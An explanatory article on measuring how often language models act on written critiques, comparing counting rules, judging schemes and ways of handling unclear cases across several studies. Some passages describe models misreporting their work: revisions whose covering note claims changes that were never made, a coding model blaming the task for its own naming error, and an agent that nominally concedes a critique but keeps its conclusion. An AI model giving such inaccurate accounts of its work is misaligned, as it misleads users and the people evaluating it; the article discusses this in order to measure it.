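# Measuring whether a language model acts on written critiques: addressed rates and the problems of judging them

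## What an addressed rate is and where it comes from

The addressed rate measures how often a language model acts on written criticism of its work. The model writes a draft, a person or another model critiques it, and the first model revises the draft. A judge, either a person or a model, then checks whether the revision fixes each fault described in the critique. The addressed rate is the share of faults that the judge counts as fixed.

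Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, deliberately damaged sound answers. In one illustration, they changed the recommended command from `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`, which deletes inactive accounts, to `DELETE FROM users`, which empties the whole table. Suppose the user replies that the WHERE clause is missing. The judge labels the fault resolved if the revision restores the clause. It labels the fault unresolved if the revision only explains the command more clearly and adds a warning about backups, even if the answer now reads much better.

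Researchers often call the model under test the *policy*, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that turns an input into an output and that training can change. An *issue* is one distinct fault or request within a critique, small enough for a judge to assess on its own. The complaint about the WHERE clause holds one issue; a reviewer's letter about a scientific paper may hold a dozen. With these terms the measure is a plain fraction:

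addressed rate = R / N

The numerator R is the number of issues the judge labels resolved in the revision. The denominator N is the number of issues the judge assessed.

An addressed rate depends on which critiques researchers count and what they treat as addressed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), two readers examined 117 issues from the original reviews of 22 model-written papers and agreed that the revisions had improved 81 of them (69%). The 117 were the issues that reviewers did not raise again when they saw the revised papers, so the rate leaves out the repeated issues, which were the most likely to be unresolved.

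The unit of counting matters as much. In an invented example, three critiques raise one, two and five issues, and the revisions resolve one, one and four of them. Counted over all issues, the rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Averaging the share resolved in each critique (100%, 50% and 80%) gives 77%. If a critique counts only when the revision resolves every issue in it, the rate is one in three, and if one resolved issue is enough, it is 100%. All four ways of counting are defensible, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

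The name also varies. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) uses the term "addressing rate" for automated review comments on GitHub, but there human developers do the revising. The rate for valid comments was 16% on the work of newcomers to a project and 3.3% on that of the most experienced contributors. The experienced contributors could presumably have made the changes but often saw no need to, so a low rate may not reflect a lack of skill.

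### How critiques reach the policy

Some critiques are used only to revise an answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model identifies one to three weak aspects of an answer and writes feedback on them, and the policy then revises its answer once while its parameters stay frozen. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish feedback by whether its effect persists. Feedback of this kind affects a single episode, whereas feedback used in training alters every later answer.

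A model can be trained on critiques by imitation. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a model write five revisions of a draft summary based on a human critique. A model then picked the revision that seemed to incorporate the critique best, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to produce that revision from the original post alone, without the draft or the critique. GPT-3 therefore practiced writing a better first draft but not acting on a critique. Later methods show the critique to the model being trained, so that it can learn to revise in response. Tayal and colleagues note that it may then also learn to follow wrong critiques.

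Reinforcement learning is the other main route. The policy produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and training makes the outputs with higher grades more likely. The policy may read the critique as text before it writes a graded revision, or the critique may be reduced to the grade, without any explanation.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Where an automatic test exists, an evaluator can often do without an addressed rate. *Seq@K* (2026) gives an example from programming. The feedback quoted a failed test, which called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. Qwen3 Coder Flash had named its function `below_zero`, and none of its revisions defined the name the test called. In its fourth attempt, the model wrote that the mismatch was a copying error in the task and kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6, given the same task and feedback, fixed its code. The test kept failing for Qwen3 Coder Flash,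 so an evaluator could tell without a judge that it had not fixed the problem.

Many critiques concern flaws that no test can detect, such as a summary that omits the main event, a report with a weak section, or advice that skips a safety step. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* that correctness is defined more loosely in text generation than in code or mathematics. Work on revising long research reports, such as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), therefore relies on a model judge that marks each report against a list of criteria. An addressed rate avoids part of this difficulty because the critique itself supplies the standard. The judge only has to decide whether the revision made the requested change, which doesn't require knowing what a perfect summary looks like.

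General quality scores are a poor substitute for an addressed rate. In a study by Scheurer and colleagues, evaluators preferred revised summaries to the original drafts 63.9% of the time when the revisions were written with the critique, and 59.4% of the time when they were written without it. A model can evidently make a summary more pleasing without addressing the fault that the critic named, so the researchers separately counted how often the revision took up the feedback.

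### From exact match to model judges

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of this kind that needed no judge. Each test sentence contained the words "nice person" and between one and ten insults drawn at random from a list of 25. The model had to remove one, two or three insults named in the prompt and change nothing else. For example, given the sentence "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and the instruction to remove "jerk", it had to produce "You are such a nice person and an idiot". A program compared the output with this target, character by character.

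Of the two largest models, both with 175 billion parameters, the original GPT-3 matched the target in 38.5% of cases and a version trained to follow instructions did so in 35.6%. No smaller model reached 9%, and the smallest stayed below 2%. The 2023 paper gives almost the same figures. The researchers concluded that only large models "accurately" incorporate feedback, which is a generous description when even the best model missed more than 60% of the time. Some of the misses may have been trivial, though. The target also drops the comma before "and an idiot", so a revision that removed the right word but kept that comma would have failed. The models are several generations old, but the experiment's design is still useful because anyone who reruns the comparison gets the same label.

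That design works only where exactly one revision is right, and a summary has no single right revision. For their main experiment, Scheurer and colleagues therefore relied on human readers. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on summaries of Reddit posts, and one researcher then checked which points the revisions had taken up. In this first count, at least 72% of the chosen revisions took up one point or more. One draft concerned a woman who suspects that her boyfriend lied about seeing an old flame. The feedback asked, among other things, for the summary to drop the word "committed", to say that the visit happened about four months into the relationship, and to mention that he had already denied it and had lied before. The chosen revision dropped the word and reported both the denial and the earlier lies, but it placed the visit "early on" in the relationship instead of giving the four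 months. A person can easily see that the revision made the other changes, although a string comparison would not recognise the wording. Whether "early on" settles the point about timing is a matter of opinion, which exact match did not require.

A year later, the same group asked a narrower question with a larger sample. Each critique now named the single most important shortcoming of a summary, and crowd workers judged whether the revision had incorporated that point. When given the critique, the policy incorporated the point in 49.6% of cases, or 57.4% when a model chose the best of five revisions.

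Wadhwa and colleagues also counted by hand, issue by issue. Their models corrected factual errors in summaries of documents. Each critique quoted the faulty passage, explained the error and suggested a fix. For 50 revisions by each model, the researchers checked whether the revision had repaired the passage as the critique asked. They calculated the share of points repaired in each response and averaged the shares. The average was 92% for GPT-4, 96% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on GPT-4's revisions, and 69% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained in a similar way.

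The rise from about 50% to over 90% can't be attributed to better models alone, because a critique that quotes the passage and supplies the correction is much easier for a policy to act on than a free-form remark from a crowd worker. The gap between 92% and 96% is too small to mean much, since it amounts to two responses out of 50. The two figures are also based on different critiques, because in the paper's main set-up each policy worked from those of its own companion model. The drop to 69% is large enough to take more seriously.

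Human reading is slow and expensive. Scheurer and colleagues put the cost of collecting their data and running their human evaluations at 40,000 dollars. They also tried using a model as the judge. They showed an instruction-trained GPT-3 the draft, the critique and the revision, asked whether the revision incorporated the feedback, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as a score. They used this score to select revisions for training, but the published rates still came from people. There was reason to be cautious about the score, because human evaluators preferred the revision it selected to a random one only 56% of the time, with a standard error of three points.

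By 2026 the published rate came from the model judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a Gemini model the conversation with the flawed answer, the critique and the revision. They prompted it to state in one sentence what the user wanted changed, compare the two versions step by step, check for new errors, give a score from 1 to 5, and finally answer true or false to whether the revision addresses the feedback. They used this method on 3,000 cases, with revisions by two policies. The Gemini models cost about 2,000 dollars for the whole study, including adding flaws to the answers. Human annotators labelled 175 samples as a check.

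The two sums cover different work, but model judging is clearly cheaper. It made measuring thousands of revisions on almost any subject affordable. But the label now comes from another language model, which can misread the critique or miss the change. The humans and the judge agreed well on the deliberately damaged answers but poorly on feedback from real users, where evaluators most need a judge.

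### Three questions in one number

However the labels are produced, a single addressed rate combines three questions. One is whether the revision resolved the issue, for example whether the WHERE clause is back and selects the right accounts. The judge's label directly measures only this, and the result depends on the labelling rule as well as on the judge.

A "resolved" label doesn't show that the critique caused the repair. A competent policy that rereads its answer might notice a command that deletes every user and correct it unprompted. The word-removal test was better at ruling this out than much of the work that followed, because when a sentence contains ten insults and the instruction names one, a policy that hasn't read the instruction can only guess which word to remove. In open-ended writing, a good critic and a good reviser tend to notice the same faults, so the policy might have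 made the same change without the critique.

The remaining question is whether training produced the ability. A policy may resolve more issues after training because it has learned to use critiques, or because it has become better at databases and now needs less help to write the correct command. It may also have been able to use critiques from the start. In the word-removal test, the original GPT-3 did at least as well as the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so instruction training does not seem to have produced whatever ability the test measured.

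## What counts as addressing an issue

Before a judge can label a revision, someone has to decide what the critique asks for, which of its remarks count, where to look for the change and how complete the change must be. Researchers have made these decisions differently, and their choices can greatly affect the addressed rate.

### Splitting the critique

People rarely write critiques as neat lists. In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had to split up thousands of reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept only the weaknesses and questions, since authors mostly reply to those. They followed the reviewer's numbering where there was any, and otherwise prompted GPT-5 to split the text into units that each express a single concern. This produced about 4.6 points per review.

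Splitting a review into separate points can count the same complaint several times. The instructions in *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), a system that helps authors reply to reviewers, therefore include a merging step. After breaking long paragraphs into technical points, the model must combine those that raise the same objection and call for the same response. In an invented example, a reviewer says in three places that a paper lacks a comparison with an older method, and once that a figure is unreadable. The revision adds the comparison but leaves the figure unchanged. The addressed rate is 75% (three of four issues) without merging and 50% (one of two) with it.

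A researcher can also give the whole critique one verdict instead of splitting it into parts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this, and it loses little information for their deliberately damaged answers because each comment concerns a single planted error. Real users may ask for two or three things in one message, and then the researcher needs a rule for judging revisions that do only some of them.

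### Discarding remarks that no revision could resolve

Some remarks give the policy nothing to act on. Sun and colleagues designed their labelling scheme in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* partly to handle this problem. They collected 5,652 comments on proposed code changes in 51 GitHub projects, 1,166 written by human reviewers and 4,486 by four automated tools. Two of the tools comment on a whole file, and the other two on a particular block of changed lines. Judging whether a comment was addressed is much the same task when a language model, rather than a human developer, makes the revisions.

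When two of the researchers tried labelling nine comments, they found that a plain yes or no didn't work. Human reviewers sometimes wrote only praise, such as "Amazing!", and the tools sometimes only summarised the code. Other comments were too vague to check, such as "Suggest to test thoroughly". The first stage of the scheme therefore sorts comments into three classes:

- *None*: the comment raises no issue and makes no suggestion.
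- *General*: it makes only overly general suggestions.
- *Valid*: it contains at least one specific suggestion that a developer could act on.

GPT-4.1 applied this filter to the full set and classed 3,955 comments (70%) as valid. About 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool failed. The filter removes comments that are hard to judge as well as those that are hard to act on. For example, a developer could respond to "test thoroughly" by writing more tests, but no judge could say when the testing had become thorough.

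Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted feedback that could improve a model for everyone, so they filtered their real user feedback. They had a Gemini model decide whether each comment would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and kept the 47.9% that passed. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of the filter's decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. In one of their examples of feedback to exclude, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A judge could easily check whether the new recipe is vegan, but the comment wouldn't improve the recipe for everyone who asked for one. Addressed rates on the filtered feedback therefore describe how often a policy corrects objective faults, and they may not hold for requests that depend on a user's taste.

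A filter can also distort the rate. Wu and colleagues matched each reviewer's point to the passage of the authors' reply that answered it, and dropped any point without a plausible match. Each passage could match only one point, so if authors answered two points in one paragraph, one could be dropped. These losses may not matter much for training a model to write useful reviews, which was the researchers' goal. But the same filter would raise an addressed rate by removing issues that authors had ignored. The researchers' manual check of 944 matched points can't measure this effect, because it included only points that had passed the filters.

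Filtering critiques before looking at the revision is safest. The human annotators in the code-review study did this. In the first stage, they read only the comment and the code under review.

### Finding the change

Sun and colleagues compared each file as the reviewer had seen it with the version that the project finally accepted. If the file had not changed, they counted any valid comment on it as unaddressed without consulting a model. This shortcut covered 3,595 of the 4,486 automated comments (80%) but only 96 of the 1,166 human ones (8%). The automated tools' low scores therefore come mostly from files that nobody changed after the review, not from a model's judgment. The method would miss a fix made in a different file, and the researchers acknowledge that looking only at the reviewed file may be insufficient in some cases.

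The shortcut is less useful for language models because they often rewrite the whole answer, although *Seq@K* reports that some models resubmit the same attempt unchanged. After a full rewrite, the judge has to find the change that matters. *LLM-REVal* used GPT-5 to extract the paragraphs relevant to each issue from the original paper and its revision. The two readers then compared the paragraphs independently, and a split vote counted against the revision. Extraction saves a lot of reading, but if GPT-5 picks the wrong paragraph, the readers miss a real fix. They also can't see whether the revision damaged other parts of the paper.

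Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead showed their judge the complete revision. For each planted error, they generated three simulated user comments: one explained how to fix the error, one pointed out the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong, in words such as "Nope." The judge always received the comment that explained the fix, whichever one the policy received. This prevents the judge from accepting an arbitrary change as a response to "Nope." Feedback from real users comes without a separate explanation of the fix. If a user says only that something is wrong, the judge can't confirm that the revision corrected the right thing, and the researchers treat those labels as an approximation.

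### Giving credit for partial fixes

In the second stage of the code-review scheme, the judge compares each valid comment with the later changes to the file and chooses one of four labels:

- *Valid-uncertain*: there is too little information to decide, usually because someone deleted the file or reorganised the code.
- *Valid-unaddressed*: the developer addressed none of the items in the comment.
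- *Valid-partially*: the developer addressed some of the items but not all, and at least one of them completely.
- *Valid-fully*: the developer addressed every item.

With *none* and *general* from the first stage, this makes six classes. Because the third label includes the word "completely", it applies to a comment with two suggestions if the developer carries out one and ignores the other, but not if the developer only partly carries out both.

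To test the scheme, Sun and colleagues drew 150 comments, 50 each from the whole-file tools, the block-level tools and human reviewers, all on files that had later changed. One of the researchers and an outside graduate student independently labelled 141 of them; the other nine had been used to develop the guidelines. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across the six classes, kappa was 0.674 for the whole-file tools, 0.734 for the block-level tools and 0.764 for human comments. A third researcher settled the disagreements.

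The researchers then tried several language models on the same comments. The best combination used GPT-4.1 for the first stage and OpenAI's o3-mini for the second. It chose the correct class out of six in 86.1% of cases, and correctly separated addressed comments from the rest in 91.5%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the combination based on its performance on the same 150 comments. They also report 97% accuracy for the full set, but that figure assumes that the label is correct for every comment on an unchanged file, so the 91.5% is a better guide to how well the models judge whether a revision addresses a comment.

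In the headline results, both partial and full fixes count as addressed. Developers addressed 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the automated ones, depending on the tool. The researchers' discussion describes these as shares of the valid comments, but in their results table they are shares of all comments, including praise and vague advice. The table below gives the published shares and, in the last column, the rates recalculated from them for valid comments only.

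| Who wrote the comments | Partial or full fixes, share of all comments | Full fixes only, share of all comments | Partial or full fixes, share of valid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60.0% | 56.0% | about 75% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (block-level) | 19.2% | 15.0% | about 25% |
| ai-codereviewer (block-level) | 6.5% | 5.9% | about 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview (whole-file) | 4.2% | 0.5% | about 7% |
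| code-review-gpt (whole-file) | 0.9% | 0.1% | about 1% |

The human rate is 56%, 60% or 75% depending on how addressed comments are counted, even though the developers' actions are the same. Human reviewers stay far ahead of every tool under all three counts, so the study's main finding doesn't depend on the choice. The gap between ai-codereviewer and ChatGPT-CodeReview does depend on it. ai-codereviewer leads by 6.5% to 4.2% when all comments count, the two are about level when only valid comments count, and ai-codereviewer's rate is more than ten times as high when only full fixes count.

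A likely reason is that a comment on a whole file tends to contain several suggestions, and developers act on one and leave the rest. The hand-labelled sample fits this explanation, since 22% of comments from whole-file tools had led to partial fixes and 4% to full ones, compared with 2% and 34% for block-level tools. A rule about partial fixes can therefore favour one style of critique over another. If the judge had labelled each suggestion separately, the number of suggestions in a comment would have mattered less.

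### Stricter rules for a yes

The most detailed written rules for judging revisions by language models come from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who planted four kinds of error in each of 500 sound answers and also gathered 1,000 cases of critical feedback from real conversations. Two policies revised every flawed answer, once with the feedback and once without it. The human annotators who checked the labels answered yes or no to whether a revision had addressed the feedback, with yes meaning that it dealt with the core of the request. Annotators were also told to answer no if the policy ignored the feedback or if the revision was one of three other kinds.

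The first is partial compliance. If a user asks for a shorter answer and a Spanish translation, and the policy only shortens the answer, the annotator answers no. The same revision would count as addressed under the code-review scheme.

Superficial fixes also count as a "no". In the guidelines' example, the policy writes that it has made the tone more formal, but the text is as informal as before. Language models can claim a change they haven't made, so a judge has to check the text itself. Wu and colleagues sorted authors' responses to reviewers into five classes: "concrete revision performed", specific plans, vague promises, defending the paper, and deflecting the point. They assigned these classes based on the replies, and a label based only on a reply can't distinguish a real revision from a false report of one.

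Other superficial fixes do change the text. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI agents take part in political debates on behalf of their users. One agent wrote an opinion in favour of world government, and its user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. A judge who took the critique literally would say the rewrite addressed it, because it acknowledged the Soviet failure, while a judge who asked what the user wanted would say it did not. Asking the judge to state the user's wish first, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, should help in such cases if the judge infers the wish correctly.

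The last kind is a regression, in which the revision fixes the fault but severely damages another important part of the answer. *Seq@K* reports that some revisions address all of the feedback but still fail because they break requirements that the previous attempt had met. Each task in that experiment had its own tests or grading criteria, which exposed the damage, but in open-ended answers someone has to notice it. The annotators for Don-Yehiya and colleagues said they could not guarantee that the revisions contained no new errors, because the answers were detailed and covered so many subjects. A yes from them therefore means that they saw the requested change and noticed no serious damage.

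Denying credit for a fix that comes with a regression is reasonable when measuring whether the user ends up with a usable answer. When measuring whether the policy can act on a critique, the rule misses some successes. A policy that restores a missing line of code but breaks another has still acted on the critique. Recording the fix and the damage under separate labels would make both measurements possible.

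The model judge's instructions were somewhat different. It gives a score from 1 to 5 and then a true-or-false verdict. A 3 means the revision addressed some of the feedback but missed key parts, and a 4 means it did well "with minor gaps". The prompt has no rule for which scores correspond to true.

This leaves room for the judge and the annotators to disagree even when they see the same facts:

- **One request out of two.** The annotators must answer no. The judge would presumably give a 3, but its instructions allow either verdict.
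- **Minor gaps.** A judge that gives a 4 will probably answer true. An annotator who applies the rule on partial compliance strictly may answer no.
- **New errors.** The annotators answer no only if the damage is severe. The judge has to report whether the revision broke anything else, but the prompt doesn't make a reported error decisive. The judge could reject a revision for a slip that an annotator would forgive, or report serious damage and still answer true.

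Planted errors mostly avoid these problems because the feedback asks for one definite correction. Feedback from real users is less definite, which may be one reason agreement was so much poorer there.

### Reasoned refusals

Both of these schemes treat a refusal as a failure, even if the refusal is correct. Sun and colleagues found 50 replies that developers had written to automated comments they had not addressed. In 64% of the replies, the developer defended the existing code, for example by saying that using type parameters was "a lot nicer" than the suggested alternative. In another 10%, the developer promised to make the change later. In the rest, developers debated the technical point or commented on the tool itself. But developers left about 4,200 automated comments unaddressed, so the replies cover little more than 1% of them. In the other cases, nobody knows whether the developer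 disagreed with the comment or never read it.

In the same study, a tool suggested that a test should check whether a data set still had exactly the same start and end times after the program had thinned it out. An experienced developer refused, explaining that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The tool then proposed a check that allowed a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer adopted it. A judge would call the tool's first comment unaddressed if they looked for the code it proposed, but resolved if they looked for the underlying concern, that data might go missing at the edges. Labelling rules need to specify which of the two to look for, since a policy may find a better solution than the one its critic suggested.

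Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, used labels under which a refusal can succeed. They studied a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. One Claude agent defends an explanation and another attacks it. A separate Claude model then splits each critique into individual demands and judges how the reply dealt with each one:

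- *Conceded*: the reply withdraws, corrects or weakens the disputed claim.
- *Answered*: the reply takes the demand seriously and offers a reason, evidence or a stated ground for refusing it.
- *Partial*: the reply engages with the demand but leaves some of it unmet.
- *Dropped*: the reply does not take up the demand.

Of 332 demands, the judge labelled 61% conceded, 27% answered, 9% partial and 3% dropped. The replies therefore took up 97% of the demands at least in part. This is much higher than most addressed rates, but it measures something different, because the *answered* label covers both replies that supply the evidence the critic wanted and replies that explain why they won't. The researchers also told the judge to ignore whether either side was scientifically right, so a bad reason counts as much as a good one. They note that the labels don't show how much the critiques changed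 the final explanations, or whether the changes were improvements.

Penalising every refusal rewards a policy for obeying mistaken critiques, but accepting any stated reason for refusing rewards it for arguing. Wu and colleagues' classes suggest a middle course because they distinguish a defence without changes from a deflection. Their ranking of the classes is less suitable here because it places a vague promise to revise above a reasoned defence. That order makes sense for estimating how persuasive a reviewer's comment was, but when a policy is being tested, the promise leaves the text unchanged and the defence may be right.

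### One critique under three schemes

An invented example shows how far the labels can diverge. A policy summarises a medical trial, and a reader writes: "The trial had 142 patients, not 412. And take out the claim that the drug is safe for children." Both are specific requests, so the critique is valid and contains two issues. The policy returns a revised summary with a short covering note. Here are four possible results:

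- **A.** The policy corrects the number and keeps the claim. The note explains that 60 of the patients were children and that none had serious side effects.
- **B.** The policy corrects the number and keeps the claim, and the note says nothing about it.
- **C.** The note says that both changes are done, but the summary is the same as before.
- **D.** The policy makes both changes, but the summary now says that the drug increased hospital admissions, when the trial found that it reduced them.

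The table applies the code-review scheme, the yes-or-no guidelines for human annotators and the engagement labels. We assume the engagement judge reads only the covering note, which in B and D mentions each change the policy made.

| Revision | Code-review scheme | Yes-or-no guidelines | Engagement labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one fix, one reasoned refusal | Valid-partially (addressed) | No | Conceded, answered |
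| B: one fix, one issue ignored | Valid-partially (addressed) | No | Conceded, dropped |
| C: fixes announced but not made | Valid-unaddressed | No | Conceded, conceded |
| D: two fixes and a serious new error | Valid-fully (addressed) | No | Conceded, conceded |

The code-review scheme gives an addressed rate of 75%, because it has no rule against new errors and gives credit for one fix out of two. The yes-or-no guidelines give 0%. The engagement judge counts seven of the eight demands as taken up, or 88%, and wrongly accepts the false note in C. Counting the changes the policy actually made gives four out of eight, or 50%.

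None of the three schemes distinguishes all four revisions. To do that, a judge would have to label each issue from the revised text and record refusals and new errors separately. Anyone could then recalculate the rate under a stricter or more lenient rule without repeating the labelling.

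## What to do with unclear cases

Even with a precise labelling rule, a judge can't always decide whether a revision resolved an issue. In Sun and colleagues' study of code review, only 76 of the 3,955 valid comments were uncertain. The researchers counted these as not addressed in the headline rate but left them out of a later analysis of the factors affecting that rate.

In other settings, most cases are unclear. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 7,747 criticisms from reviews of 101 machine-learning papers with the papers themselves. The model upheld 28.9% of the criticisms, refuted 15.0%, and reached no clear verdict on the other 56.1%. Judging a revision is similar, since it also involves comparing a written criticism with a text.

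### Causes and repairs

Some critiques are too vague to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) instructed its critique writers to be specific, to keep unrelated issues separate, and to avoid remarks such as "This answer could be better". Existing critiques can be rewritten. Liu and colleagues had a model turn each reviewer's remark into a statement that a reader could mark true or false. "How did you choose these learning rates?" became "The paper explains how the learning rates were chosen." The model wrote no statement for "The discussion is too vague" because no checkable statement captures it. Rewriting therefore works for most requests and questions but not for judgments that give no specifics.

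Rewriting can also change what the critic asked for. Kikuta (2026) guarded against this in *Edit Recommendation*, a study of whether language models can predict a user's next request. A model broke each real request into a list of required changes, then checked the list against a paraphrase of the request. The paraphrase asks for the same edit, so it should meet every requirement. If it didn't, the model revised the list, for up to three rounds. After that, it kept the last version even if the check had failed, so some faulty lists may remain.

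A heavy rewrite causes a different problem, because the passage the critic complained about may be gone. Suppose a critic says that an essay gives the wrong date for a treaty, and the policy cuts the whole paragraph. The error is gone, but readers never learn the right date. The judge can already see what happened, so more context or a historian wouldn't help. Researchers can instead write a rule for such cases before labelling starts. They might count a request for a correction as resolved only if the revision gives the correct fact, and a request for a deletion as resolved whenever the passage is gone.

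If the policy has moved or reworded the passage a critique refers to, the judge has to find it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, critics who called an answer inaccurate or incoherent had to highlight the part they meant, and a judge could start searching from that highlighted text.

Sometimes the judge lacks information. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), on training agents with written critiques, includes instructions for a model that reviews each step of a customer-service agent. The reviewer sees the conversation, the agent's rules and its tools, but not the reference solution, the scoring criteria, the user's hidden scenario or the database. A judge who sees only the draft, the critique and the revision likewise lacks the information to assess a critique such as "that isn't the figure I sent you last week". Showing the judge the earlier messages solves the problem.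 But if the user only wrote "Nope" and nobody recorded what was wrong, the missing information can't be given to the judge.

Missing information can also produce a confident label that is wrong. Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers, not the submissions that the reviewers had read. One reviewer complained that a paper didn't mention work by de Haan and colleagues, and the model refuted the complaint by quoting a sentence that discusses that work. The reviewer may have overlooked the sentence, or the authors may have added it in response to the review, in which case the criticism was correct and the revision addressed it. The researchers can't tell which happened. Of the 1,164 refuted criticisms, 89.1% similarly depended on something being missing. A judge of revisions needs both versions to tell whether a critique was mistaken or the revision addressed it.

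Other cases need expertise. A judge may see that the policy has changed a step in a proof but not know whether the new step is valid. An expert can settle this, and only has to read the cases that the first judge found unclear. Even a second reader without special expertise may help. In Kikuta's study, a language model screened samples for genuine edit requests, and a human annotator later reviewed 49 that it had rejected as borderline and found 28 of them clear.

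Cases are hardest when competent readers disagree about what the critique asks for. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish two reasons, ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, so a user who wants a "more professional" report might mean the tone, the layout or the quality of the evidence. A vague word has one meaning with a fuzzy boundary. Defining the word removes the ambiguity but leaves borderline cases, such as whether "early on" is close enough to "about four months into the relationship". If the critic is available, researchers can ask what they meant. Otherwise, adding more judges only measures how divided readers are, and "unclear" is still the accurate label.

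### Recording why a case is unclear

Medical researchers have long used an "unclear" label when grading clinical trials. With the original Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, reviewers rated the risk as low, high or unclear. They could choose "unclear" because the trial report gave too little detail, or because they knew what had happened but not whether it had biased the result. Writing to the trial's investigators might resolve the first doubt but not the second. The 2019 revision separated the two by letting reviewers answer "no information" to individual questions and making the middle grade "some concerns".

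Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction. Their model could label a criticism valid, refuted, partial, "out of scope" if the paper's text couldn't settle it, or "unclear" if the model couldn't tell. An out-of-scope case may only need another source. When a criticism depended on other literature or on facts about the world, the model could also consult the web, and 37 of its refutations rest on what it found. However, the results table combines the partial, out-of-scope and unclear cases, so readers can't see how many a better source might have settled.

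The researchers also required evidence for the clear verdicts. To call a criticism refuted, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program checked that the words appeared there and downgraded the verdict if they didn't. To call a criticism valid, the model had to list at least three terms it had searched for without success. The prompt also included the instruction "When unsure, say unclear. Never guess refuted."

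An evaluator could similarly accept a "yes" only if the judge quotes the part of the revision that resolves the issue. This would catch changes that the policy announces but doesn't make, as long as the quotation comes from the revised text and not the covering note. However, the program can only confirm that the quoted words exist, not that they resolve the issue. For deletions, where a successful revision leaves nothing to quote, the judge would have to list search terms instead. If only a "yes" requires evidence, doubtful cases will tend to be judged "no" or "unclear", which lowers the addressed rate.

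### Ways of counting

Let R be the number of issues labelled yes, U the number labelled unclear, and N the number of all judged issues, including the unclear ones. Researchers can then report:

- **Unclear cases dropped:** R / (N − U)
- **Unclear cases counted as no:** R / N
- **Unclear cases counted as half:** (R + U/2) / N
- **All three shares:** R / N for yes, (N − R − U) / N for no, and U / N for unclear
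- **The range:** from R / N, if every unclear case is really a no, to (R + U) / N, if every one is really a yes

In an invented example, two models each revise drafts in response to the same 200 issues. Model A gets 120 "yes" verdicts, 50 "no" and 30 "unclear". Model B gets 124 "yes", 36 "no" and 40 "unclear".

| Way of counting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear dropped | 70.6% | 77.5% |
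| Unclear counted as no | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Unclear counted as half | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Yes / no / unclear | 60% / 25% / 15% | 62% / 18% / 20% |
| Range | 60–75% | 62–82% |

Model B leads under every rule that gives a single number, by about seven points when unclear cases are dropped but only two when they count as no. Model A could still be the better model, because the ranges overlap. If 20 of A's unclear cases were really resolved and only 10 of B's, A would have fixed 140 issues and B 134.

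If the same share of unclear cases is resolved for both models, B comes out ahead, whatever that share is. A can come out ahead only if its share is larger. That is plausible, because B might rewrite the whole answer when it can't find a fix, which would leave the judge with many unclear cases that are really failures. Checking the 70 unclear cases by hand would show which model is ahead, and a sample from each model might be enough.

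Counting each unclear case as half means guessing that half of these cases are resolved. It also confuses doubt with partial success, because a case gets half a point whether the policy made one of two requested changes or the judge could not decide. Reporting the addressed, unaddressed and unclear shares is safer, and readers can calculate every other figure from them. The range reflects only the unclear labels, not errors in the clear ones or how much the result would change with a different set of critiques.

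Sometimes the ranking is the same however the unclear cases are counted. In one part of *LLM-REVal*, annotators compared 15 pairs of papers, each with one written by people and one by a model, and could choose "tie" if they couldn't tell which was better. Two annotators judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the model's in 33.3%, which leaves 10% for ties. If every tie had gone to the model's paper, its share would still have been 43.3%. The ties therefore don't change which kind of paper was preferred, though with just 30 verdicts the result could be due to chance.

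### When dropping unclear cases is safe

Dropping unclear cases gives the right rate only if the policy resolved the same share of them as of the clear ones. The size of the error is easy to calculate:

error = u × (c − d)

Let u be the share of all cases that are unclear, c the share of clear cases that are resolved, and d the share of unclear cases that are really resolved. For model B, u is 20% and c is 77.5%. If model B had resolved only 30% of the unclear cases, its true rate would be 68%, and dropping the unclear cases would overstate that rate by 9.5 points.

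Liu and colleagues sorted criticisms into *concrete* ones, which a reader can settle from the paper itself, *conceptual* ones, which express a judgment such as "the techniques look incremental", and ones that depend on other work or facts about the world. Their results suggest that unclear cases often differ from the rest.

| Type of criticism | Number | Upheld | Refuted | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
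| Concrete | 5,527 | 34.1% | 18.2% | 47.7% |
| Conceptual | 1,776 | 13.9% | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| Depends on outside sources | 444 | 24.3% | 8.8% | 66.9% |

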